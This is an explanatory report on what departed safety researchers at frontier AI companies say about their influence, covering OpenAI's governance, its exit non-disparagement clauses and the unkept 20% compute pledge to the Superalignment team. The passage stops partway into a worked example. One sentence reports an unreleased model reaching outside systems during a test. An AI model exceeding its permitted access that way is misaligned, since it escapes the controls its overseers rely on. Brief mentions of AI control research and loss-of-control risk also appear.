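# What departed AI safety researchers report about their influence inside AI companies

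## Who are the leavers, and what would count as influence?

Frontier AI companies, also called labs, train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all employ staff to make the models safe. Since 2020, and in larger numbers since 2024, some of those staff have left and publicly described how much they could change while they worked there. Anthropic's founders were part of an early wave of departures from OpenAI, as PBS News (2026) noted when it reported that a researcher had quit Anthropic.

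Outsiders see little of how these companies make decisions, and the companies themselves describe the stakes as very high. When OpenAI announced a new safety team in July 2023, it admitted that it had no solution for "steering and controlling a potentially superintelligent AI", meaning one far more capable than people. A *leaver* here is anyone who worked at a frontier AI company, resigned or was dismissed, and then described the work there.

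### What safety staff do, and who makes the decisions

Some safety staff do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on aligning AI more capable than humans from July 2023 to May 2024. It had about 25 members when the company disbanded it. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that in one of the team's experiments, a weaker model controlled a stronger one.

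Others test models before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) names three areas to watch: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines a "High" level of ability in each area. For example, a model reaches that level in the first area if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's rule is not to release a model at the High level until safeguards have reduced the risk far enough.

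Policy advice is another kind of safety work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, worked on how companies and governments should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. The company's AGI Readiness team advised on the same subject until OpenAI dissolved it in late 2024. OpenAI (2025) also describes platform safety teams, which write the rules for using its products and act against users who break them.

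Safety staff depend on other people's decisions for nearly everything they need. The clearest example is compute, the chip time used for training and experiments. OpenAI reviews its compute budget every quarter, and researchers can request extra, called flex compute, between reviews. Kahn reports that Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the Superalignment team when its flex requests had failed, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in those decisions.

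OpenAI has published its chain of command for releases. Testers report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff from across the company. The group reviews the safeguards and can recommend approving the launch, running further tests or strengthening protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. Chief executive Sam Altman was a member when the board created the committee in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). That September, OpenAI turned it into an independent body under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman was no longer on it.

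The advisory group kept its role in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, but the reporting lines around it have since changed. In July 2026, as the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, the company placed its safety teams under a new vice-president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second such merger in under two years. A month later, OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

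It is harder to say who decides what researchers may publish. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that he believed OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in those decisions.

### Expected influence, realised influence and four kinds of power

Expected influence is what a person believed, on joining or while employed, they could change about the company's decisions. Realised influence is a change in a company decision that would not have happened without that person or team. A leaver's disappointment is the gap between the two, so it depends on what the person expected as well as on how the company behaved. For example, someone who expected only to be consulted, and was, has no gap to report.

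Accounts of life inside the companies also tend to conflate four positions a safety researcher might hold: being present when a decision is made, being asked for advice, having to sign off, and being able to stop the decision. A hypothetical example helps distinguish them.

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on Monday. The Thursday before, a tester called Priya finds that in 4 of 40 trials the model helps a novice past a difficult step in making a known toxin. She wants two weeks to build a filter. The head of product wants to keep the Monday launch because a rival is launching on Tuesday.

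If Priya is only in the room, she attends the launch meeting and can speak up, but nobody has to ask for her view or answer it. If the company asks for her advice, she writes a recommendation to wait. The executive in charge has to read it but can still launch on Monday.

A sign-off gives her more influence, because the launch normally can't go ahead until she signs the launch form. But the chief executive might be able to sign in her place, or somebody might classify the model as a minor update that needs no form. Even then, her refusal would delay the others and leave a written record.

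Priya can stop the launch only if nobody in the company can go ahead over her objection. The head of product then has to fix the model, persuade her, or get the board to change the rule.

Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, once explained that he wanted a seat "at the table" so that he could help decide safety issues when they came up. The words appear in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, an essay by Turner, a researcher who resigned from the company. A seat at the table does not necessarily let a person decide anything, and Turner's complaint is largely that it did not.

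Under OpenAI's published framework, the Safety Advisory Group only advises on releases, but it must approve the threat models, which are written descriptions of how an AI system could lead to severe harm. The framework also bars the release of a "High" model without sufficient safeguards. That rule may work as a power to stop a launch, but leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, so the group's influence depends largely on how leaders treat its advice. The framework can't show how they treat it in practice, which is one reason to listen to people who worked there.

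A person can have either formal power or realised influence without the other. Suppose Priya has only an advisory role, but the chief executive trusts her and postpones a launch because of her memo. She has more realised influence than a colleague who must sign off on launches and always does. If the launch instead slips by two weeks because the data centre is short of chips, Priya gets exactly the delay she asked for but has had no realised influence. Someone who can stop launches can also have influence without using that power, if the product team builds a filter early because it knows that person would object.

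This makes realised influence difficult to establish from testimony. Leavers can usually say with some confidence whether they attended a meeting, wrote a memo or had to sign a form, but they can only guess what the company would have done without them. The executives who made the decision are better placed to know their own reasons. Leavers' guesses are safer for failures than for successes. If Priya asks for a two-week delay and the company releases the model on Monday with no filter, she did not get the delay, whatever anyone's reasons were. She may still have changed something smaller, such as the warning published with the model.

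### The main leavers

The table lists some of the people whose departures drew the most attention. They differed a good deal in what they were able to observe.

| Leaver | Company and role | Worked on safety? | Left | Form of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | OpenAI, Superalignment researcher | Yes | February 2024 | Interviews; testimony to a US Senate subcommittee |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, governance researcher | Yes | April 2024 | Interviews; open letters |
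| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, chief scientist and co-head of Superalignment | Yes, and an executive | May 2024 | Brief public statement; later a sworn deposition |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, co-head of Superalignment | Yes | May 2024 | Posts on X |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, senior adviser for AGI Readiness | Yes, on policy | October 2024 | Essay |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, researcher and economist | No | February 2026 | Essay |
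| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, head of safeguards research | Yes | 9 February 2026 | Open letter on X |
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind, research scientist | Yes | 9 June 2026 | Essay |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, model training; earlier at OpenAI | No | September 2026 | Posts on X; interview |

Coxon's resignation reached the largest audience. His post had more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Press coverage placed it in a line of safety resignations, but Coxon was on the pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of a model's training, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) noted. He can speak about the mood among the people who build the models and about the pressure to race, but he would mostly have known at second hand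 whether the company granted a safety team's requests.

Two safety leads still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed parts of Coxon's post, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. They confirmed that AI developers think their technology could cause human extinction, but their remarks do not show how much say safety staff have.

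Hitzig's case is further from the subject, since she resigned on the day OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, according to *Time To Resign?* by AI for the rest of us. Turner worked on alignment, but he fought a military contract, not a decision about a model release or research budget.

### The clauses that kept people quiet

Until May 2024, most people who left OpenAI could not have appeared in such a table without risking a great deal of money. OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that is "vested" once the employee has earned it. Departing employees received an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticize OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then violated the agreement, could lose all of their vested equity, which for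 many was probably worth millions of dollars. Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported these terms in a May 2024 article, and the programmer Simon Willison published an extract from it.

Companies often ask departing staff to keep secrets. But in a comment that Business Insider repeated, California employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes called it "egregious and unusual" to threaten pay that a person has already earned. A letter sent with the termination papers gave people 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their units.

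Kokotajlo, who joined in 2022 and left two years later, refused to sign because he wanted to be free to speak. The refusal put about $2 million of his equity at risk, according to TIME.

Piper's article appeared on Friday 17 May 2024, and the terms lasted less than another week. The next day Altman posted that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The following Wednesday Vox published company documents that were hard to reconcile with this. Altman had signed incorporation papers in April 2023, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline. In a message that the blogger Hasnain quotes from Vox's report, Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Altman may not have known about the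 provision, since people do sign incorporation papers without reading every clause. Kwon's account is harder to believe, because the letter stated the condition in one plain sentence.

On Thursday 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Kokotajlo's equity was therefore safe, though he could not have known that when he refused to sign. The company also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). Under a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Senior people with lawyers seem the most likely to have negotiated one, so the exception may cover some of those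 who saw the most inside the company.

The clauses determined who went on the record. Kahn's report on the Superalignment team's compute came out two days before the withdrawal and relied on half a dozen anonymous sources, who feared for their jobs, their vested equity or both. Sutskever, who had led the team and sat on the board, said on leaving only that he was moving to a project that meant a lot to him personally. Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice* pointed to the agreements as a possible reason he had not said more. That suspicion is reasonable but unproven, since people also keep quiet out of loyalty or because they have nothing to complain about.

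The same doubt applies to a much larger group. According to the essay *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, written soon after the withdrawal, the clause covered hundreds of former employees, few of whom had publicly confirmed their release. The title refers to the "warrant canary", a notice on a company's website that it has never received a secret government demand for data. If the notice disappears, readers can infer that the company may have received one. Former OpenAI staff could similarly declare that they were free to criticise the company, and a missing declaration would then be some evidence that a person was not. Without such a declaration, a former employee's silence isn't evidence of satisfaction or of complaint. Kokotajlo estimated to Goldman that about 14 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had left by August 2024, but he did not claim to know why each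 of them went.

Money still affects who speaks. Coxon told Axios that he resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, and that he still held equity in OpenAI. Confidentiality agreements also remained in force after the change of May 2024, and Kokotajlo was still under one when he spoke to TIME. These agreements protect a company's information but do not forbid criticism itself. A leaver bound by one can call a decision reckless but may not be free to publish the memo that would prove it.

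## What did Leike, Kokotajlo and their colleagues expect, and what did they report?

Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Zoë Hitzig have all said publicly what they hoped for when they joined OpenAI and what they found there. They wanted different things from the company, so they report different gaps between the influence they expected and the influence they had.

### Jan Leike

Leike wrote on X on 17 May 2024, the day after his last day at OpenAI, that he had joined because he thought it would be the best place in the world to study how to control AI much smarter than people. The blog post *OpenAI Exodus* reprints his thread in full. He was able to do much of the research he came to do. In about three years, his team produced InstructGPT, an early language model trained on people's ratings of its answers, and found ways to use AI to help explain the inner workings of other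 AI systems.

He had less success influencing the company's priorities, which he had disputed with OpenAI's leaders "for quite some time". He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for its next generations of models. The subjects he considered neglected extended well beyond his own research to security, monitoring and the effects of AI on society. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. It had sometimes struggled to get compute, although OpenAI had publicly pledged it a fifth of the company's computing power. His best-known charge, that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", supplied the headline for Goldman and Kahn (2024), *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

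Leike wrote that the disagreement finally reached a breaking point but didn't say what that point was. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, Bloomberg reported that it was Sutskever's departure earlier that week.

As an executive, Leike argued with the company's leaders directly, so his account of a long disagreement with them deserves a lot of weight. But his thread is very general. He doesn't name any release he tried to stop or anyone who turned him down. *OpenAI Exodus* presumes that the "shiny products" included GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched that week, but this is a guess.

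Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), they wrote that they did not yet know when their more capable systems would meet the company's safety bar for release, and that it was fine if this delayed the releases. A forum thread, *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, quotes more of the reply, in which they say that AI systems able to act on a user's behalf will need "an enormous amount of foundational work" before OpenAI can deliver them safely, and promise rigorous testing.

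The post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]* dismisses the reply as not really saying anything. That seems a little harsh, since when a chief executive says in public that safety may delay a launch, his staff can quote it back to him. But the passage is about releases. Leike's most concrete complaint was about compute, and a later launch would not have given his team more of it.

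OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team and spread its work across the company, which critics took as a demotion. But several AI safety experts told The Information that it might have been a mistake to separate the team from the rest of OpenAI's research at all. If they were right, some of the difficulty Leike described came from the way OpenAI had set up his team, and more compute would have only partly helped. The new arrangement did not settle quickly either, as John Schulman, the co-founder who in May had seemed set to take over the alignment work, had left the company by late August.

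### Daniel Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo told Vox in 2024 that he had joined OpenAI two years earlier "with substantial hope that OpenAI would rise to the occasion". He expected the company to behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI. Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, described his colleagues' motives in a 2022 post, *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. His impression, which he did not base on a survey, was that only a minority would give reducing existential risk from AI (the risk that it destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future) as their main reason for joining. He thought the share was larger among people who had joined to work on safety.

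A safety researcher who arrived in 2022 could not reasonably have expected to win a staff vote. They would have had to influence the company by persuading its leaders, or through rules that bound the leaders in advance.

Kokotajlo's plan was of the second kind. He described it to Goldman in August 2024 as a three-step effort by OpenAI and the wider industry. Companies would study the long-term risks of AGI, then promise how they would react if a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Governments would then use those voluntary promises as a template for laws.

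He told Goldman that what had happened since was "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan. The first two steps had partly happened by then, since OpenAI had adopted a Preparedness Framework with risk thresholds. The problem was the third step, because that month OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the most powerful models. Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to the bill's sponsor that the company's objections did not seem to be in good faith. Kokotajlo said he was disappointed by OpenAI's position but not surprised.

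Kokotajlo said that people inside the company who thought mainly about AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized". His doubts began before November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back within days. Three board members who focused on AGI safety lost their seats, which for Kokotajlo "sort of sealed the deal". He also felt that Altman and Brockman had been gathering power since then, but admitted that he had no view of what went on behind the scenes. He can report how the company felt to a researcher, but he is a worse witness than Leike to how its leaders made decisions.

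Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leadership to handle AGI responsibly, and he later regretted not leaving sooner. He refused to sign the exit agreement, which put at risk equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI Exodus*. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had been "very tempted" to sign and give the money away. He and his wife decided to refuse because they thought OpenAI was on a path to ruin for itself and the world.

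Kokotajlo told Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, that people at the highest level of the AI companies had discussed the main risks for years, including losing control of AI and a small group using it to seize power. He left OpenAI partly because he thought it was not "dispositionally on track" to make the right decisions about either risk. If he is right, more memos warning leaders about these risks would not have helped much.

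He also told 80,000 Hours that he thinks most of the people who stay don't expect alignment to be very difficult and believe they can solve it along the way. But he said a significant group thinks it will be hard and still wants its own company to win the race, so that the company can slow down near the end and use some of its lead to work on safety. Their hope is much like the one he had when he joined OpenAI in 2022, because both depend on leaders becoming more careful when they have the most to lose by it.

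By August 2026 Kokotajlo was slightly more hopeful. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had just signed a petition asking for governments to be able to slow AI development. He told Lawfare it was "really encouraging" that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. He said the companies' plan until recently had basically been to race ahead without slowing down. The endorsement shows that a large group of staff can change what a company says in public. It does not yet count as realised influence in the sense used here, because neither company had changed a decision about its own models.

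### From about 30 safety staff to about 16

Kokotajlo said OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024, which is the best-known figure about the departures. He did not think the people who left had coordinated. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he told Goldman.

The count comes from one former employee, but it can be roughly checked. Goldman named eight people who had left in the preceding months, including Schulman and the researchers Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. *OpenAI Exodus* had already listed seven safety researchers who had left by mid-May, among them Leike, Sutskever, Saunders and Kokotajlo himself. No name appears on both lists, so they total 15, close to the 14 departures his figures imply. The starting figure is plausible too. Leike had said in an interview about six months before he resigned that the Superalignment team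 had about 20 people, and a few others, like Kokotajlo, worked on AGI safety outside it.

So nearly half of the group probably did leave. Kokotajlo suspected, but did not know, that they left because they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. The work went on after the team ended. Some of his friends had moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects, and other staff worked on the safety of the models already in use.

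An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial, but did not address Kokotajlo's count. OpenAI could have published its own if his was badly wrong.

### William Saunders

Saunders has given the most detailed account of the four, and it includes a success. He worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, first on the Alignment team and then on Superalignment, which grew out of it. In a short biography posted under the name William_S, he describes his work on using language models to find mistakes in other models' output. He later managed four people who built a tool for examining what happens inside a model.

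In *Principles for the AGI Race*, an August 2024 essay, Saunders writes that he aimed to prepare for the possibility that OpenAI would succeed in building AGI and then go on to something smarter. He was never sure that the company would handle it well. He told a podcast in July 2024 that he used to ask himself whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo programme or the Titanic. Windows Central quotes him complaining that when OpenAI released things, its priorities were "more like a product company". Tangermann, in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*, reports the same interview and says Saunders concluded that he did not want to work for "the Titanic of AI".

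Saunders tried to change how OpenAI made decisions. He writes that he proposed ideas to people in power and "felt like I was ignored". He does not say what most of the ideas were, so a reader can't judge whether the leaders were wrong to pass over them.

He is much more specific about the first Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI drew up in 2023. Its highest risk level, "Critical", covered systems that could endanger all of humanity, such as a model that could find and exploit flaws in all software or one that could help create a new pathogen able to kill millions of people. The first draft set out how to measure these risks but left open whether OpenAI would release a model it knew was Critical. During the discussion, a senior executive asked, more or less, whether Saunders couldn't imagine a situation in which he would want to release one.

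Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should promise not to release any model at the High or Critical level unless it could first reduce the risk. OpenAI made that promise, and Saunders credits it for doing so. The current framework's rule against releasing High models without sufficient safeguards originated in that commitment.

This is better evidence of actual influence than most departed researchers can offer, because Saunders can compare a draft from before the argument with a text from after it. It isn't proof, since first drafts often leave things out and its writer might have added the promise anyway. But a senior executive was openly arguing the other side, which makes that less likely.

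He was not satisfied with this success because the chief executive could still overrule the Safety Advisory Group. In *Scoop*, Saunders made the same point to the writer Gary Marcus, saying that Altman could release a truly dangerous future model over the objections of lawyers and engineers, and perhaps without the board hearing about it first. This claim concerns what the rules allowed and does not mean that Altman had ever done it.

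Saunders (2024) also complained about security when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee that September. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, he said that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said that the company had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in its testing for dangerous abilities. The security claim is stronger because he describes a specific weakness that he could observe himself and that OpenAI could have denied, whereas he gives no example of a rushed test.

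Saunders resigned on 15 February 2024. The crisis of November 2023 had made him lose trust in both sides. He doubted that the old board could govern the company, and he doubted that the company's leaders were acting in good faith. He originally meant to leave quietly to avoid causing problems for colleagues who wanted to stay, and when people asked why he had quit, he answered "no comment".

The exit agreement changed his mind. He writes that it "broke my trust completely". He also saw that it undermined the framework he had helped to improve, because OpenAI could dismiss a member of the Safety Advisory Group who objected to a release and then use that person's equity to stop them from telling the public or the government about it.

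So part of the distrust in his essay and testimony developed after he had decided to leave, and it may have made him judge the earlier years more harshly. But he has also corrected himself in OpenAI's favour. He first wrote in the essay that he had seen no serious attempt to find an alternative to racing other companies. He later added that there had been one, which failed but deserved partial credit.

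### Zoë Hitzig

Hitzig left almost two years after the others, over the advertisements OpenAI had begun testing in ChatGPT. She explained why in a New York Times essay, which the Indian newspaper DT Next republished as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*.

She wrote that she had once believed she could help the people building AI "get ahead of the problems it would create". In two years at OpenAI, she helped shape how it built and priced its models, and guided early safety policies before the standards were set. Her influence was modest and practical. She complained that OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer, but she did not say that anyone had taken her influence away.

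Hitzig does not object to advertising itself, because AI is expensive to run. She worries because people have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts, partly because they thought it had nothing to sell them. OpenAI has promised to label the advertisements clearly and to keep them from affecting the answers. She expects the first version to keep these promises but doubts that later versions will, because the company will by then depend on the revenue. She compares OpenAI to Facebook, which once promised its users a vote on policy changes and later abolished the votes.

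Her argument is therefore a forecast, and OpenAI could still prove it wrong by keeping its promises. She suggests ways to make that more likely, such as an independent board with binding power over the use of conversations for advertising, or a cooperative that would hold users' data on their behalf. She doesn't say in the essay whether she put either idea to anyone at OpenAI, so the essay isn't evidence that the company turned them down.

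### Resources, decisions and trust

The four accounts contain three separate complaints: safety staff had too few resources, they had no say in decisions, and they no longer trusted the company's leaders. Each complaint needs different evidence and a different remedy, though news reports tend to merge them into a single story about safety losing to profit.

Leike complained of a lack of resources, and Saunders told the Senate that the team as a whole lacked them. Outsiders could in principle check this against records of what the team requested and received. A shortage alone would prove little, since nearly every researcher at an AI company would like more chips, but it matters more here because OpenAI had promised this team a specific share.

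The complaint about decisions comes mainly from Saunders and Kokotajlo, and OpenAI's own documents confirm the formal part of it. Saunders's evidence is mixed on how often the leaders listened in practice. He felt ignored when he proposed ideas himself, but he and his colleagues got their promise into the framework when they objected together.

Kokotajlo and Saunders say outright that they lost trust in the leadership, and Hitzig comes close to saying so when she predicts that OpenAI will break its own rules. Leike was more restrained. He wrote about a disagreement over priorities, never mentioned Altman, and ended by telling OpenAI's staff that he was counting on them. An anonymous source told Vox that trust was collapsing more widely, "bit by bit, like dominoes falling one by one".

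Altman has since explained the departures himself, telling the New Yorker in 2026 that his "vibes" did not really fit with much of traditional AI safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. Tech Brew reports that he also said OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". On this account, he and the researchers who left saw the subject differently, and his position is a respectable one. Goldman notes that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun consider talk of AI threatening humanity overblown, and an executive who agreed with them would naturally spend less on preventing such a threat.

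A difference in outlook could explain a small chip budget, and perhaps even a habit of ignoring proposals, but not the exit agreements, which Saunders would have had reason to resent whatever he thought about AGI. A company also can't easily repair lost trust with concessions. OpenAI gave Saunders the promise he had argued for, but its value depended on the judgement of a chief executive he no longer believed. He instead asked the Senate for testing by outsiders and legal protection for employees who report problems.

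## What became of OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute?

Leike's complaint that his team struggled for compute is easier to check than most complaints from departed researchers, because OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power when it announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Ten months later it dissolved the team, and people who knew the team's work said the team had never received anything close to a fifth. OpenAI says it is still keeping the promise. Both sides could be right, because OpenAI worded the pledge so loosely that a very small amount of compute might satisfy it for years.

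### The wording of July 2023

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) makes the pledge twice, in slightly different words. In the opening paragraph, the company writes that it is starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promises "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. It calls the new team its chief bet but adds that it expects many teams to contribute. Most people would read the first version as a budget for the team, but the second would let other teams working on the same problem use some of the compute.

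The promise was also ambiguous. A fifth of OpenAI's compute could have meant a fifth of its chips for as long as the promise lasted, or a fixed quantity of chip time that the company could hand out slowly or all at once. OpenAI did not specify which it meant, how much compute it had secured, how quickly the 20% would arrive or who would keep track of it.

The words "to date" in OpenAI's promise fixed the amount in July 2023. In the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike explained that they covered all the compute OpenAI had access to at that moment, plus everything it had already ordered. The base was therefore larger than the chips then running, but later orders would not increase it.

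Not everyone noticed this limit. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) kept the full phrase, but the South China Morning Post dropped "to date" and wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include chips it had not yet bought. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Leike for the 80,000 Hours podcast a few weeks after the announcement, told listeners that OpenAI would give the project over 20% of its computational resources. Later in the interview, he asked Leike about the difference on behalf of a sceptical listener.

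### What Leike thought he had been given

Leike told Filan that the share had to be big enough to show that OpenAI was serious. He thought it was the largest single investment anyone had made in alignment, and plausibly larger than all the others combined. But if it had been much larger, he said, people could have asked whether OpenAI could "actually realistically do this", since it needed a lot of compute to keep training leading models.

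Leike's research plan depended on having the chips. His team wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, check that it could be trusted, and then run it on a huge scale to work out how to align something far more intelligent. Leike did not expect the team to grow past a hundred people in the four years. Copies of the AI system would eventually do most of the work, and more chips would mean more copies. He described this as turning compute into alignment. With 20% promised, his team could expect to have the compute when it was ready to use it.

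A plan like this needs much less compute at the start than at the end. Leike wanted to know within two years which techniques would work, and to have the automated researcher mostly finished within three. He told Wiblin that none of the existing methods was really ready to run at scale. He told Filan that the team still had a lot of work to do on how to use the compute wisely, and that it might need much less than the full amount, or a lot more. So OpenAI would have had a legitimate reason to give the team a modest amount of compute in 2023 and a large amount in 2026.

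Leike's comments also give some support to the defence OpenAI used a year later. When Wiblin suggested that the new team must have an extremely high amount of compute per person, Leike replied that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, his researchers might develop a method and hand it to another team that was better at scaling things up, which would then use most of the compute.

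Leike was not worried about running out of compute. He told Wiblin he was "pretty confident" that with a good plan for spending more, the team could make a really strong case for a lot more. He also took the pledge as a sign of good faith, since nobody had forced OpenAI to make it. His comments are an unusually clear record of the influence he expected to have, made before anything had gone wrong.

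### How the team asked for chips

The reserve does not seem to have existed as a separate budget. Kahn's half-dozen anonymous sources said OpenAI never allocated the 20% to the team, which instead received a much smaller share through the ordinary quarterly budget.

The team had to apply for flex compute to cover any needs that came up between budgets. Senior executives, including Murati, routinely refused these requests, and McGrew relayed the refusals. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

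The missing reserve mattered because the team could make a case for extra compute, but executives decided whether to grant it. Suppose a researcher on the team finds in February that a method works on a small model and wants to try it on a large one, which would use more than half of the team's budget for the quarter. If OpenAI had set the pledged compute aside, the team could run the test that week and tell the executives afterwards. Without a reserve, it has to apply to them first. If they refuse, it can cancel other experiments or wait until April, when it will compete with every other team's plans for the next quarter.

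Kahn's sources stressed that the executives turned down the team's requests even though its total compute never came near 20%. A refusal would have been ordinary budgeting if the team had already been using 19% of the company's compute, but it was using a small fraction of what the company had publicly promised. The executives needed some other reason to refuse, and the sources do not report one.

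It would help to know how often other teams' flex requests failed. If nearly every team was refused, the refusals are better evidence of a chip shortage than of what executives thought of safety research. But a shortage would not be much of an excuse, because a promise of a fixed share matters most when chips are scarce.

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortages started. Five said that access got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and lost his standing in the company. In Kahn's paraphrase, a sixth objected that shortages had "plagued" the team from the beginning. If the problem began in November, OpenAI may have meant to keep its promise until the team lost its most powerful advocate, but if it began in July, the company announced the pledge without ever budgeting for it.

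The two accounts are closer than they look, since something can only get worse if it was already somewhat bad. Leike wrote in his thread about "sometimes" struggling for compute over the previous few months, which fits the five better. An exchange between Leike and Murati that came to light in 2026 fits the sixth.

### One to two per cent

Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker, for an April 2026 investigation of Altman, that the team actually received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Kahn's sources did not give a figure. The blogger thezvi quotes the main passages of the investigation in *OpenAI #16*, and Tech Brew's summary gives the same range.

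The age of the chips affects what the percentage means. If an old chip does a third as much work per hour as a new one, a team with 2% of the company's chips, all of them old, would have well under 1% of its computing power. The four people may have allowed for this, but the quoted passage doesn't make clear whether they were counting chips or computing power.

The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this. As thezvi quotes it, the denial comes directly after the claim about better hardware, and it does not dispute that the team received 1% to 2% of the company's compute. If OpenAI had given the team ten times as much, it would have had every reason to say so.

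The evidence for a figure far below 20% is therefore fairly strong, though less independent than it first seems. The New Yorker's four people may overlap with Kahn's six, and all of them may have felt bitter about how the team ended. But they spoke to two publications almost two years apart, and Leike had complained about compute under his own name before either article appeared. The evidence for the exact range is weaker, because few people at a company can see the whole compute budget and none of the four has published a document.

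According to the New Yorker, Leike complained to Murati, the chief technology officer, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Thezvi quotes no response from her. By his own account, Leike had been careful to support a share that OpenAI could realistically provide. If the New Yorker's account is accurate, he could do much less than he had expected. In the summer of 2023 he thought he could get extra chips by making a strong case, but less than a year later he could not get the ones originally promised.

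Murati may well have been right about the budget. But by her reported answer, the fault lay with whoever approved the announcement, and the team had been planning its work around a number that at least one top executive did not believe in. It is unclear from her answer when she stopped believing in it. She may have had doubts in July 2023, or she may have said "never" in the heat of an argument about a budget that had since become impossible.

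Leike told the New Yorker that the pledge "was a pretty effective retention tool". OpenAI had published it in a post that also advertised jobs to excellent machine-learning researchers who had not worked on alignment before. People joined or stayed because they expected a large amount of compute, which the magazine estimated could be worth more than a billion dollars.

Thezvi covers this under the heading "Superalignment Was Always Fake". He is especially angry that OpenAI proposed the number itself and that people heard it was unrealistic only after they had acted on it. The anger is understandable, but "always fake" goes further than the evidence. OpenAI put its chief scientist in charge and let the team grow to about 25 people, which it would probably not have done for a fake project. Leike's remark about retention describes what the pledge achieved. He may have meant that this was its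 purpose, but he did not say so. It seems more likely that executives meant different things by the pledge and that nobody made them agree on a budget before publishing it.

### A worked example

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI planned to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for the first three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

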